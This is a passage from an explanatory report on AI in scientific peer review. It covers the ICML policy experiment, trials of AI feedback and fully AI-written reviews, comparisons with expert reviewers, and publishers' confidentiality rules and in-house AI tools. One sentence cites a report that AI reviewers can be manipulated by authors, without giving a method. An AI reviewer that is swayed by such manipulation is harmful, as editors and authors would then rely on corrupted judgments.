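Area chairs also rated the quality of the reviews. They rated reviews of papers under the permissive policy slightly higher, by 0.08 on a standardised scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Accounting for review length halved this difference. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that the researchers padded without adding useful information. The two groups of randomised reviewers received practically the same ratings.

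The difference in ratings between the papers may partly reflect who reviewed them. The team assigned the papers at random, but reviewers who preferred the permissive policy could only review papers that allowed it, so the two sets of papers had different kinds of reviewers as well as different rules. The comparison of randomised reviewers avoids this problem and showed no difference in quality.

Among surveyed reviewers who used an LLM, 76.3% reported spending less time, 76.2% reported better reviews, and 57.2% felt more confident in their evaluations. But in the randomised experiment, permission to use an LLM did not improve reviewers' confidence or the ratings area chairs gave their reviews. Reviewers may have overestimated the benefit, or the experiment may have been unable to detect it. The ratings also measure quality imperfectly, because area chairs did not systematically check whether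 each criticism was correct. Their form placed a review that "appears to be fully LLM-generated" in the lowest category, so they might have marked down a useful review for its style.

### Why it tested the rules and not AI itself

The experiment compared reviewers who were allowed to use an LLM with reviewers who were not. Many who were not allowed to use one did so anyway, and some who were allowed to did not. If every reviewer had ignored the rules, the two groups would have written the same kind of reviews even if using an LLM had a large effect on a review.

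The ban did change reviewers' behaviour. Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews from the randomised reviewers under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% from those under the permissive policy. The ban thus kept AI text out of roughly 13 more reviews in every 100. About half the reviews under the ban still contained AI text, and about a third would have had none under either policy.

A rough calculation shows how much this limits the conclusions. If the policies affected scores only by changing who used AI, then

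effect of using AI ≈ difference in scores between policies ÷ difference in the share using AI.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores was −0.067 to 0.071. Dividing both ends by 0.128, the difference Pangram measured in the share of reviews containing AI text, gives a range of about −0.5 to 0.55 points. The results are therefore consistent with AI use raising or lowering a score by as much as half a point on the six-point scale, which could easily decide the outcome of a borderline paper.

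The survey's reported usage rates of 22.5% and 91.5% differ by 69 percentage points, which would give a much narrower range for the effect, about a tenth of a point in either direction. But the surveyed reviewers had mostly chosen their policies, and those under the ban probably under-reported their use, so the true difference in use was almost certainly smaller and the range wider. Estimating AI's effect on scores from the experiment requires knowing how many reviewers in each group used it.

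An average effect near zero could also result from changes that cancel out. An LLM might make one reviewer more generous by explaining a difficult contribution, and another harsher by supplying a list of weaknesses.

The results are more useful to conference organisers, who set the rules but can't make every reviewer follow them. The results suggest that switching from a ban to ICML's permissive policy would not noticeably change which papers are accepted, at least among reviewers who are happy with either policy. They can't show what would happen if reviewers obeyed a ban.

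NeurIPS is testing AI use more directly with volunteers among its 2026 reviewers. It assigns them to review without an LLM, with one they can use freely, or with one that comes with more guidance. The organisers log everything reviewers enter and the LLM's responses, so they won't have to rely on reviewers' memories or AI detectors to know who used AI for what.

### Reading the Frontiers figure in light of ICML

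The similarity between ICML's 50.5% and Frontiers' 53% is mostly a coincidence. The ICML figure combines reviewers under the ban, 22.5% of whom reported using an LLM, with reviewers under the permissive policy, 91.5% of whom did. About 63% were under the ban and 37% under the permissive policy, and weighting the rates by that split gives 48%. If the split had been reversed and the rates had stayed the same, the result would have been 66%. Frontiers' respondents also reviewed under a variety of rules, so its 53% depends partly on how many of them reviewed for journals that allow AI.

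The ICML results also suggest that surveys can miss a lot of forbidden use. The three surveys that found rates near 30% may therefore have underestimated use, particularly IOP Publishing's, since the company asked its own reviewers about something it restricts. Frontiers' respondents may have had less reason to conceal their use.

ICML's reviewers are unusual, so these results don't show that 53% is the right figure for reviewers in general. They work in machine learning, so many understand LLMs well and use them every day. They are also under more pressure than most journal reviewers. ICML's main track produced 90,822 reviews from 17,310 reviewers, an average of more than five each. Plagiarism Today gave the same two reasons for suspecting heavy AI use at ICLR 2026, where reviewers had two weeks to assess five papers.

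Many of ICML's reviewers also had little choice about reviewing, because one author of every submission had to be nominated as a reviewer. More than a third of the survey's respondents did not yet have a PhD.

The ICML survey also took place a year after Frontiers' survey, when better models were available. Even its 91.5% figure under the permissive policy does not predict the rate among other reviewers who are allowed to use AI, because most reviewers under that policy had asked for permission.

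## What AI assistance does to the quality of reviews

The ICML trial compared two sets of rules and found almost no difference in scores or ratings. Other researchers have studied the effect of AI itself, using systems that comment on a person's review, help a reviewer on request, or write the whole review. To measure quality, some ask authors and editors whether a review is useful, some check whether its claims about the paper are accurate, and others plant errors in papers and count how many the review identifies.

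### AI feedback on human reviews

In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report a randomised controlled trial on the reviews for ICLR 2025. They randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback from an AI system. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review chosen for feedback, the system posted suggestions visible only to the reviewer and the programme chairs. Reviewers were free to ignore the suggestions.

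The system ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from June 2024, and looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of the model drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed any that were inaccurate or petty, and a fifth formatted the result. The feedback then had to pass automated checks. The team designed the system to improve the points a reviewer had already made, not to suggest new ones.

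Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison slightly favors the system because it omits 3,521 reviews that the team selected for feedback but that got none, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. If nobody revised any of those, the rate for all the selected reviews would still be 22.4%. The feedback therefore led to at least 13 extra revisions for every 100 selected reviews.

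The revised reviews were 80 words longer on average. To find out whether they were also better, the team showed two AI researchers the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without saying which was which. The researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

That result applies only to reviewers who took most of the advice, because the team chose reviews where the reviewer had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. Nobody rated the reviews that people in the control group had revised on their own. Reviewers who revise without AI probably improve their reviews more often than not, so the AI can't account for the whole 89%.

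The team's published examples also show how such feedback can go wrong. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models, and the system pointed to a table in the paper with Llama results. The reviewer then asked for results on a newer Llama model instead, so the feedback corrected a careless question but left the authors with a request for another experiment. Another reviewer pasted two of the system's example questions into the review word for word, so the system added content to the review, which its designers had tried to avoid.

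The effects on the rest of the process were small. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers in the feedback group, and those reviewers wrote 5.5% longer responses. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, although a longer reply may also mean the authors had more demands to answer. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

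The system rarely told reviewers that they had misunderstood a paper, because the team required it to be certain and to quote the passage that proved the mistake. In most of its feedback, it asked reviewers to be more specific. The trial is good evidence that AI can make a person's criticisms clearer, but little evidence that it can make them more correct.

### Reviewers who use AI on their own initiative

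*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) studied reviewers at ICLR 2024 who had chosen to use AI themselves, like the AI users in the Frontiers survey. The researchers used the detector GPTZero to classify 28,028 reviews as human or AI-assisted, which produced their 15.8% estimate, and then compared the two groups' scores.

They first compared reviews of the same paper, so that differences between papers couldn't affect the result. The AI-assisted reviews scored papers 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. When an AI-assisted review and a human review gave a paper different scores, the AI-assisted one was higher in 53.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if AI use and scores were unrelated.

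To see whether the higher scores affected decisions, the team paired each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had only human reviews. Both papers had the same number of reviews and identical scores from all but one reviewer. For example, a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and one AI-assisted review might be paired with a paper that three people had scored 6, 5 and 7. When several papers qualified, the team used software to choose the one with the most similar abstract and reviews.

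ICLR accepted the papers with an AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often than those with only human reviews. The reported p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 5.8 points, so the effect could be negligible or quite large. Among borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, the acceptance rate was 73.6% for those with only human reviews and 4.9 points higher for those with an AI-assisted review.

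This design accounts for differences between papers much better than for differences between reviewers. Liang and colleagues found that AI text is more common in reviews by people who feel unsure of their judgement, and an unsure reviewer may hesitate to reject a paper with or without a chatbot. If that explains the higher scores, they would remain even if nobody used AI. Comparing each reviewer's AI-assisted reviews with their other reviews would help to separate this explanation from an effect of AI itself.

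The matching was also fairly loose. The team accepted any pair of papers with a text similarity above 0.1, where 1 means practically identical, although it confirmed that the pairs were more alike than randomly chosen ones. The near-zero effects in the ICML trial don't contradict these results, because that trial could not have detected a difference as small as 0.14 points.

Higher scores don't necessarily mean worse reviews. Human reviewers may be too harsh, and a chatbot may help someone appreciate a difficult paper. Russo Latona and colleagues point out that they did not measure the quality of the reviews. Their results raise a concern about fairness, since the outcome for a borderline paper may depend on whether one of its reviewers used AI.

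Wu and colleagues studied what reviewers wrote about in 188,198 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS between 2016 and 2025. They used software to label each sentence by subject, such as clarity, originality or replicability (whether other researchers could repeat the work). After LLMs became available, reviews grew longer and more fluent, and reviewers paid more attention to summaries and clarity and less to originality and replicability. These differences were larger between reviews with signs of AI use and those without.

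Arithmetic may explain some of this. Suppose two of the 20 sentences in a review concern originality. If a chatbot adds five sentences of summary, the share on originality falls from 10% to 8%, even though the reviewer has removed nothing. The conferences also grew quickly over these years and recruited many new reviewers, who may write differently from experienced ones. Wu's team also used Liang's method to identify AI-assisted reviews, though it was designed for whole collections.

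Still, one would expect this pattern if many reviewers used chatbots to write more without thinking more about the paper. An editor who has read the abstract gains little from a longer summary, but may well need a specialist to point out that someone has published the idea before.

### The AI reviews at AAAI-26

When an AI system writes the whole review, researchers don't need a detector to identify the source. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest example, the system that reviewed 22,977 papers for AAAI-26. It ran on GPT-5, OpenAI's most capable available model at the time, and produced all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper.

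The system examined each paper in five stages. It assessed whether the evidence supported the paper's main argument, how clearly the authors presented it, whether the experiments were adequate, whether the mathematics and algorithms were correct, and how the work compared with earlier research. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related papers. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper and revised it. The organisers did not let it give scores or recommend a decision.

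The team also checked the 1,356 citations in 100 randomly chosen reviews for invented references. It found only one mistake, a real paper that the system had attributed to the wrong venue.

Authors and committee members could rate both the AI and the human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, and the team received 5,834 responses. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). But respondents found them more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), to contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

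The respondents knew which reviews came from AI, and few people took part. The team received only 575 responses from authors about AI reviews, or one for every 40 papers. Authors provided 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rate all reviews more harshly than committee members do, combining the two groups exaggerates the AI's lead. That can't fully explain the lead, though, because it was larger among authors than among committee members.

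Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would struggle to catch, and 49% that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty and importance.

Biswas and colleagues also tested how many errors the system could catch. They had an LLM plant 783 errors, one at a time, in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. They reviewed each altered paper twice, once with the full system and once with a single prompt, and had another model judge whether each review identified the error.

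| Type of error | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Main argument | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments and evaluation | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance and related work | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The team did not ask people to review the altered papers, so the test doesn't show whether 64% is better or worse than a typical reviewer would do. It does show that the system was much better at checking the work than at placing it in its field. The system caught 53% of the errors about a paper's place in its field during the stage devoted to significance, but it left some of them out of the final review, so it had some trouble deciding which problems mattered as well as finding them.

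### AI against well-paid experts

AAAI's human reviewers were mostly volunteers working to a deadline. For *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) sought stronger human reviews to compare with AI reviews. They used 134 reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help authors improve papers before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey about their review, 88% rated its quality high or very high.

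King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same manuscripts in two setups. In one, it received the instructions that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers and had no tools. In the other, it received a specially written prompt and could search the web. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the reviews in pairs. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

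The AI review won in 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, the choice depended on the order of the two reviews, so the human review never won. The AI reviews also led in all seven areas that GPT-5.5 considered, including theory, methods and the use of sources.

An AI judge may score reviews higher because they are written in an AI's style. King and Worthington therefore had the human reviews rewritten in that style, and the AI reviews kept their advantage, as the researcher Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*. The advantage also held among reviews of similar length. But the AI judge and the AI reviewer may also share standards for what makes a good review. In the blog post *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) cites the criticism that AI systems think alike. If the reviewer tends to list many fixable problems and the judge scores such lists above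 one deep objection, rewriting the human reviews won't remove the bias.

King and Worthington also asked three former journal editors to judge ten pairs each, without telling them that AI had written any of the reviews. The editors preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, but they had not read the manuscripts, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). They could tell which review was clearer and more thorough, but not reliably whether its criticisms were right or whether it had missed the paper's main flaw. In a later check, GPT-5.5 had the full manuscript and still chose the AI review in at least 132 pairs, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*.

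The evidence on accuracy is less subjective. King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, using only AI reviews written without web access. They found errors in 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%) and 152 of 956 assessments of human claims (15.9%). At seven or eight assessments per review, about 35% of the AI reviews and 71% of the human ones would contain at least one error if errors were spread at random. This check finds false statements, but not important problems that a reviewer failed to mention.

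Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, lists further objections: almost all the manuscripts were quantitative, an LLM had generated the areas for comparison, and the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. King and Worthington describe a wider range of research, including purely qualitative studies, but this doesn't show how the AI performed on the few qualitative papers. Erz still considers LLMs excellent at reviewing and uses them on his own drafts.

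RapidPeer tells its reviewers to focus on helping the author rather than on whether a paper suits a particular journal. Turner therefore thinks that the results support using AI to improve papers, but that an accountable person should still decide what to publish. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors who followed the AI's advice produced better papers.

### Less favourable results

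Other comparisons put AI closer to human reviewers, or behind them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) had expert scientists judge individual criticisms from human and AI reviews. In their comparison of whole reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat a paper's top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. That is a strong result against the best of several reviewers, but much weaker than the one at Harvard, where AI won almost every time.

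King and Worthington cite two journal studies from 2026 with conflicting results. Rajakumar and colleagues compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, and found that the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points. In Zancanaro and colleagues' study of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human reviews on five of seven criteria.

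Authors don't always prefer AI reviews either. Li describes a 2026 study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Authors may favour whichever review makes less work for them, as Li acknowledges, but they also know their papers far better than an outside editor does.

The worst results for AI come from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), in which two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers had scored the clearly rejected papers 3.4 on average and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. When the models read only the text, their average scores for every group were between 7.0 and 7.2, so an editor could not have used them to tell weak papers from strong ones.

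Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, such as a speed-up of 2.5 times in the abstract when the results gave 2.25. An LLM compared the reviews with an answer key, and a person who rechecked 63 of its decisions agreed with 92% of them. The models found only 12.1% of the errors. Telling the models to cross-check numbers and figures raised this to 22.2%. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the models had not been given.

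Like the AAAI-26 team, Alharbi didn't test how many of the planted errors human reviewers would find. A busy reviewer might also miss a small contradiction between an abstract and a table, so the models' low detection rate doesn't show that people would do better. The inflated scores are stronger evidence against these models, because Alharbi could compare them directly with human scores.

| Study | Models | Sample | Judges | Result |
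|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | GPT-5 in a multi-stage system | 22,977 conference papers, 5,834 survey responses | Authors and committee members | AI ahead on six of nine criteria |
| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | 124 manuscripts | GPT-5.5 and three former editors | AI preferred in 132 of 134 pairs and 26 of 30 editors' judgments |
| *BMJ Open* comparison | ChatGPT | 119 articles | Comparison of the points raised | Human reviews more detailed and varied |
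| Cardiology comparison | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini | 40 manuscripts | Two editors, unaware of the source | AI ahead on five of seven criteria |
| Alharbi | Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large | 165 conference papers, 145 planted errors | Human scores and an answer key applied by an LLM | 12% to 22% of errors found, scores inflated |

### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they used different models. Alharbi's models were well behind the leading systems when the study appeared in August 2026, while Claude Opus 4.8 was far more capable. "ChatGPT" can refer to many different models, so the *BMJ Open* study may reveal little about current ones. Better models generally produced better results, but the studies also used different papers and judges, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the model.

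The prompt matters too. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), notes that models with no special training for reviewing tend to give generic and overly positive feedback. At AAAI-26, the multi-stage system caught 64% of planted errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt. Most reviewers who paste a manuscript into a chatbot are doing something closer to the single prompt, so they shouldn't expect the full system's results. Newer models may need less help, since Claude Opus 4.8, given only the ordinary reviewer instructions, made fewer false claims than the human experts.

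King and Worthington found that AI had a larger advantage over rapidPeer's paid experts than it had over AAAI's reviewers, perhaps because they used a newer model and mostly relied on an AI judge. This suggests that AI doesn't only look good beside tired volunteers. But the choice of human reviewers still affects what a result means. An editor who can't find a willing specialist needs to know how AI compares with the reviewers who are available. A comparison like CMU's is what an editor needs when an excellent specialist has agreed to review.

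Finally, a long AI review may catch more errors and include fewer false claims, yet be less useful because the main problem is hard to find among 30 minor ones. Such a long list is a bigger problem at a journal that requires authors to answer every comment. Li, who has seen an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a single paper, notes that authors at AAAI-26 did not have to answer the AI's comments one by one. He found no study that tested AI reviews in a realistic cycle of review, response and revision.

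Most of these studies also assume that authors submit papers in good faith, but *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports that AI reviewers can be manipulated.

### Does AI help most with methods?

The AAAI-26 results support part of Frontiers' argument that AI is most valuable for examining methods and rigour. The AI reviews beat human reviews by the most at identifying technical errors, and the system caught about three-quarters of the planted errors in experiments and correctness. It was weakest on significance, where respondents also trusted it least. Li is sceptical of AI reviews in general but agrees that spotting errors is one of AI's strengths.

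A reviewer could therefore reasonably ask a strong model to check a proof or a statistical test, and decide personally whether the result matters. In the painkiller trial, a good model would probably notice that the authors had excluded the patients who dropped out. It might also list a dozen smaller faults, some of them imaginary, and the reviewer would have to work out which affected the conclusion. The AAAI-26 respondents thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors than human reviews did, but King and Worthington found the opposite with a newer model.

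The results also depend on the tool. A reviewer who relied on one of Alharbi's models to check a paper's numbers would have missed most of the planted errors, and might have concluded from the fluent, favourable review that the paper was sound.

None of these studies directly tested the use that Frontiers recommends, in which a reviewer asks AI to check the methods and then writes the report. Thakkar's trial improved reviews mainly by making them more specific, which is closer to the surface work that Frontiers considers less valuable. At AAAI-26, committee members received a detailed technical review of every paper, and almost half agreed that it had found problems a person would struggle to catch, but only 13.8% reported that it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

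## What reviewers may do with AI and what journals disclose

Authors submit their manuscripts in confidence, so a reviewer who uses AI can break a journal's rules even if the model is excellent and the reviewer checks everything it produces. Publishers' rules on AI mostly start with this duty of confidentiality, then limit how much of the judgement a reviewer may hand over to AI.

### What happens to a manuscript in a chatbot

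When a reviewer pastes a manuscript into a public chatbot, the text goes to the servers of the company that runs the chatbot, and the conversation normally stays in the reviewer's account. The company's terms determine whether it may store the text, let staff read it to investigate abuse, pass it to contractors or use it to train later models.

Stored conversations can also become research data. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent through a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. All three work for OpenAI or are paid by it. They could analyse the messages only because OpenAI had kept them, though the study is not evidence that anyone misused an unpublished paper.

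If the company does train on the manuscript, the model is unlikely to be able to reproduce one document among billions, although models do sometimes memorise distinctive passages. The more certain harm is that a company the authors never dealt with now has an unpublished result that they agreed to show to an editor and a few reviewers. Elsevier, one of the largest academic publishers, warns in its *Generative AI policies for journals* that uploading may also violate authors' proprietary rights and, if the paper contains personal information, data privacy rights. In the painkiller trial, that information could include details about individual patients.

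Elsevier calls an AI tool private if its operator keeps the text no longer than the service requires, does not train on it and does not share it with third parties. Many chatbots let users opt out of training, but an ordinary account with training switched off may still fail the other two conditions. In *Using AI in peer review with confidence*, Panda (2026) explains to Elsevier's reviewers that free tools are often not private by default. Even a paid or institutional version needs checking. A reader of one article on AI in peer review asked which current tools have adequate privacy standards, and none of the published replies named one.

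A closed tool inside the publisher's system avoids most of the confidentiality risk, because the publisher already has the manuscript. Frontiers says in its *AIRA Review Guide* instructions for editors that its in-house assistant shares no unpublished material with external AI tools, training models or databases. A model that runs entirely on the reviewer's computer would also keep the manuscript away from other companies, though most publishers' rules make no exception for it.

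Trying to detect AI use can itself breach confidentiality. Springer Nature warns in its *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* that some institutional AI-text detectors keep uploaded documents and train on them.

### Five sets of rules

Under Elsevier's policy, updated in June 2026, reviewers may not put any part of a manuscript into an AI tool, even a private one, because that still shares unpublished research with a third party. They may use a private tool to improve the language and structure of their report or to search for background literature, but they must disclose this unless the tool only checked spelling, grammar or punctuation.

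Elsevier's previous rule was much stricter. It barred reviewers from uploading even their own report for polishing, since the report might contain confidential information, and from using AI to assist in the scientific review at all. Journals at universities in Indonesia and Malaysia have reproduced this rule in their own *Generative AI Policies* and *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies*. A reviewer who remembers the old rule, or reviews for a journal that copied it, may believe that Elsevier's current rule forbids something it allows.

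In July 2025, just after Frontiers finished its survey, Springer Nature's *Peer Review Policy, Process and Guidance* asked reviewers not to upload manuscripts into generative AI tools and to declare any AI that had supported their evaluation. The company replaced its rules in September 2026. It now considers how someone used AI, and the impact, risk and human oversight involved, rather than whether they used it (*Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance*).

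The new rules sort uses of AI into three colour categories. Polishing language and clarifying a reviewer's comments are green, or low risk. Amber uses, such as recommending a statistical test or comparing results with earlier literature, may influence a judgement and need checking and disclosure. Delegating the review to an LLM is red and forbidden. Reviewers may use secure tools or ones their institution has approved, and "limited use of manuscript content may be acceptable" if the tool's privacy terms are good enough.

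Springer Nature wrote one list of examples for authors, reviewers and editors, so reviewers have to work out where their own tasks belong. For example, "comparing methodological options" is green, but suggesting a methodological approach is amber. A reviewer who asks whether the authors should have used a different test is arguably doing both.

In its *AIRA Review Guide* instructions, Frontiers tells reviewers never to share manuscripts or review reports with external AI tools. They may use only its own assistant. They must read the whole manuscript, verify the assistant's answers and declare that they used it, and they must not copy its text directly into the review.

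Two smaller organisations show how far the rules differ. The French science publisher EDP Sciences, in its *Policies and guidelines*, forbids reviewers to have AI generate, draft or substantially edit a report. PREreview, where researchers publicly review preprints (papers already posted online), has no confidential manuscripts to protect. It still tells reviewers never to feed a whole preprint to an AI model and ask for a review, according to Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*. PREreview objects that people should write reviews and that the preprint's text might end up in training data without its authors' consent.

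| Organisation | Uploading the manuscript | Polishing a finished report | Drafting the report | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontiers | Only in its own tool | Not in outside tools, and no pasting of text from its own | No pasting of AI text | Required |
| Elsevier | No | Yes, in a private tool and without manuscript content | No | Required, except for basic spelling and grammar checks |
| Springer Nature | Limited content, in secure or approved tools | Yes, in secure or approved tools | AI may draft explanatory summaries but not supply the critique | Expected of reviewers |
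| EDP Sciences | No for editors, and presumably for reviewers | Light edits at most | No | Does not arise for drafting or heavy editing, which it bans |
| PREreview | Not a whole preprint in order to get a review | Yes | AI may help with ideas and structure | Required for ideas, structure or polishing throughout, but not for a few sentences |

Funders set rules for reviewers of grant applications, which can reveal untested ideas. In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques.

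### One report under three publishers' rules

Suppose the reviewer of the painkiller trial has finished her report and wants her university's secure chatbot to make one line more polite: "they dropped a quarter of the patients, so I can't trust the effect".

She may use AI to polish her review at a Springer Nature journal, because polishing is a green use, her university has approved the tool, and the dropout rate probably falls within the limited manuscript content that the publisher tolerates. She should also disclose the use, since *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), the company's summary for reviewers, lists disclosure as a duty. However, its entry for green uses only recommends disclosure, on the grounds that it is good for trust.

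At an Elsevier journal she may use AI to polish the report, but Panda advises reviewers to share no text, data, figures or findings from the manuscript, and the dropout rate in her line is a finding. She would have to remove it first, perhaps by asking the chatbot to rephrase "they dropped [some] of [the group], so I can't trust [the result]", and fill in the gaps afterwards. This is awkward for one sentence and hardly practical for a whole report. The more specific her criticisms are, the less of the report she can paste. In her comments to the authors, she then names the tool and explains why she used it.

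At a Frontiers journal she may not use the university's chatbot, because the ban on external tools covers review reports. She could ask the in-house assistant whether her criticism is clear, but she would have to rewrite it herself and declare in the review questionnaire that she used the assistant. Frontiers argues for wider AI use more openly than the other two publishers, yet it has the strictest rule for this common task.

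If she had used a free public chatbot that trains on users' text, she would have broken the rules of all three.

### Is AI use "often against guidance"?

*Nature*'s headline about the Frontiers survey ended with "often against guidance", as Briefly records, but the 53% figure covers all surveyed reviewers who use AI, whether or not they break rules. Counting breaches would require knowing which journal each review was for, the journal's rule at the time, which tool the reviewer used and what they typed into it.

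Two surveys suggest that perhaps one reviewer in seven had at some point used AI in a way that many publishers forbade. A reviewer who has a chatbot summarise a manuscript normally has to give it the text, and in mid-2025 Springer asked reviewers not to do that. If Frontiers' task figures refer to AI users, about 15% of all reviewers used AI to summarise findings. In IOP Publishing's survey, 46 of 348 respondents (13%) had used it to digest or summarise the article.

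This estimate could be too high or too low. Some of those reviewers may have used an approved tool or reviewed for a journal with no rule. Others may have uploaded a manuscript to check its statistics without asking for a summary. Using AI to polish a report is harder to classify. In 2025 it would have broken Elsevier's older rule, if that rule was still in force, but not Springer's rule against uploading manuscripts.

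IOP Publishing makes a claim similar to *Nature*'s. It says that more than a third of its respondents used generative AI to write or augment reports, against many publishers' policies. But its own count was slightly under a third and included uses such as translation.

"Often" is therefore plausible, particularly since more than a fifth of the surveyed ICML reviewers who had been banned from using LLMs admitted using one. But the Frontiers survey didn't measure how often reviewers broke rules on AI use, and many of the 53% probably broke none.

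### The AI tools that journals run themselves

NextShark reported from the Frontiers survey that 75% of researchers cannot tell whether journals use AI. The large publishers do, at nearly every stage.

Elsevier gives its editors AI tools that suggest reviewers, assess whether a paper suits the journal and look for duplicate submissions. Its staff use AI for completeness and integrity checks before publication, and for copy editing and proofs after acceptance. In its slides *Ethical publishing in the age of AI* (2026), Springer Nature describes a tool that detects fake and nonsense text and says that the company has used AI for over ten years.

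Frontiers' AIRA system runs more than 40 checks for problems such as plagiarism within seconds of submission, according to the company's *Research integrity* page. Frontiers also reports there that its team blocks or rejects around 45% of manuscripts before peer review, so that figure isn't the share rejected by software alone.

These tools mostly screen papers before a reviewer sees them, but the newer ones are used during the review itself. Frontiers' Review Guide is a chat window in the reviewer's workspace, with prepared questions about the study's integrity and accuracy. Reviewers can also ask it to summarise the paper, extract its claims or look for gaps. In October 2026 Springer Nature announced a similar prototype in *Springer Nature and Google DeepMind collaborate to enhance the peer review experience* (2026). The prototype analyses text, charts and figures and points reviewers to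 parts that may need closer attention. It uses Google's Gemini models on a private platform that Springer Nature controls, so a closed tool can still depend on another company's model.

Frontiers expects its handling editors to notice if a reviewer relies too heavily on AI. The warning signs it gives them include repetitive language, unexplained terminology and too many em dashes. These signs are weak evidence, because a person writing in a second language may well repeat phrases, and even purpose-built detectors perform poorly on polished reviews.

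### What journals tell authors

Elsevier lists its uses of AI on a public page but adds that they vary by journal, and suggests contacting the journal with questions. Authors can learn from the page what Elsevier might run on a manuscript, but not what it did run. Frontiers promises to label every AI-powered feature so that people know when they are dealing with one. Such labels help a reviewer looking at a chat window, but not an author whose paper triggered a check in the background. Springer Nature promises to declare substantive AI use in published content, except in supplementary material such as key points and plain-language summaries.

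An author could read all of this and still not know whether a particular journal used AI on their paper. Reviewers are often no better informed. One commenter on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen pointed out that most reviewers don't know which checks a publisher has already made, so they can't concentrate on questions that need their expertise.

Publishers require authors to disclose more about AI use than they disclose themselves. Elsevier requires authors to state which AI tool they used, why they used it and how much they oversaw it. The Times Higher Education opinion article *Authors, reviewers and editors should not be left to endure AI anxiety* proposes a similar statement covering the tool, the task, the stage and how the author checked the output.

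A journal could meet the same standard in its decision letter. For the painkiller trial, the journal might explain that software compared the text with published articles and examined the figures, that it flagged two paragraphs of the methods section, and that an editor read the flag and dismissed it. This matters most when AI contributes to a rejection, because authors can't contest a finding they don't know about. The letter should also mention any AI use that the reviewers declared. Elsevier's reviewers put their declaration in the comments to the authors, while Frontiers collects it through a questionnaire, so the authors may not see it.

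Journals have one good reason to withhold some details of their integrity checks. Paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research papers, could use those details to evade the checks. This justifies keeping the thresholds and methods secret, but not the fact that a check took place.

### Frontiers' guidance and its argument about misconduct

In April 2026 Frontiers followed its whitepaper with practical guidance, which it announced in *Frontiers launches unique AI practical guidance for researchers, editors, and reviewers*. The guidance has six principles, abbreviated as BE WISE: be transparent, ensure accountability, work with the right tools, inform yourself, safeguard integrity and embed equity.

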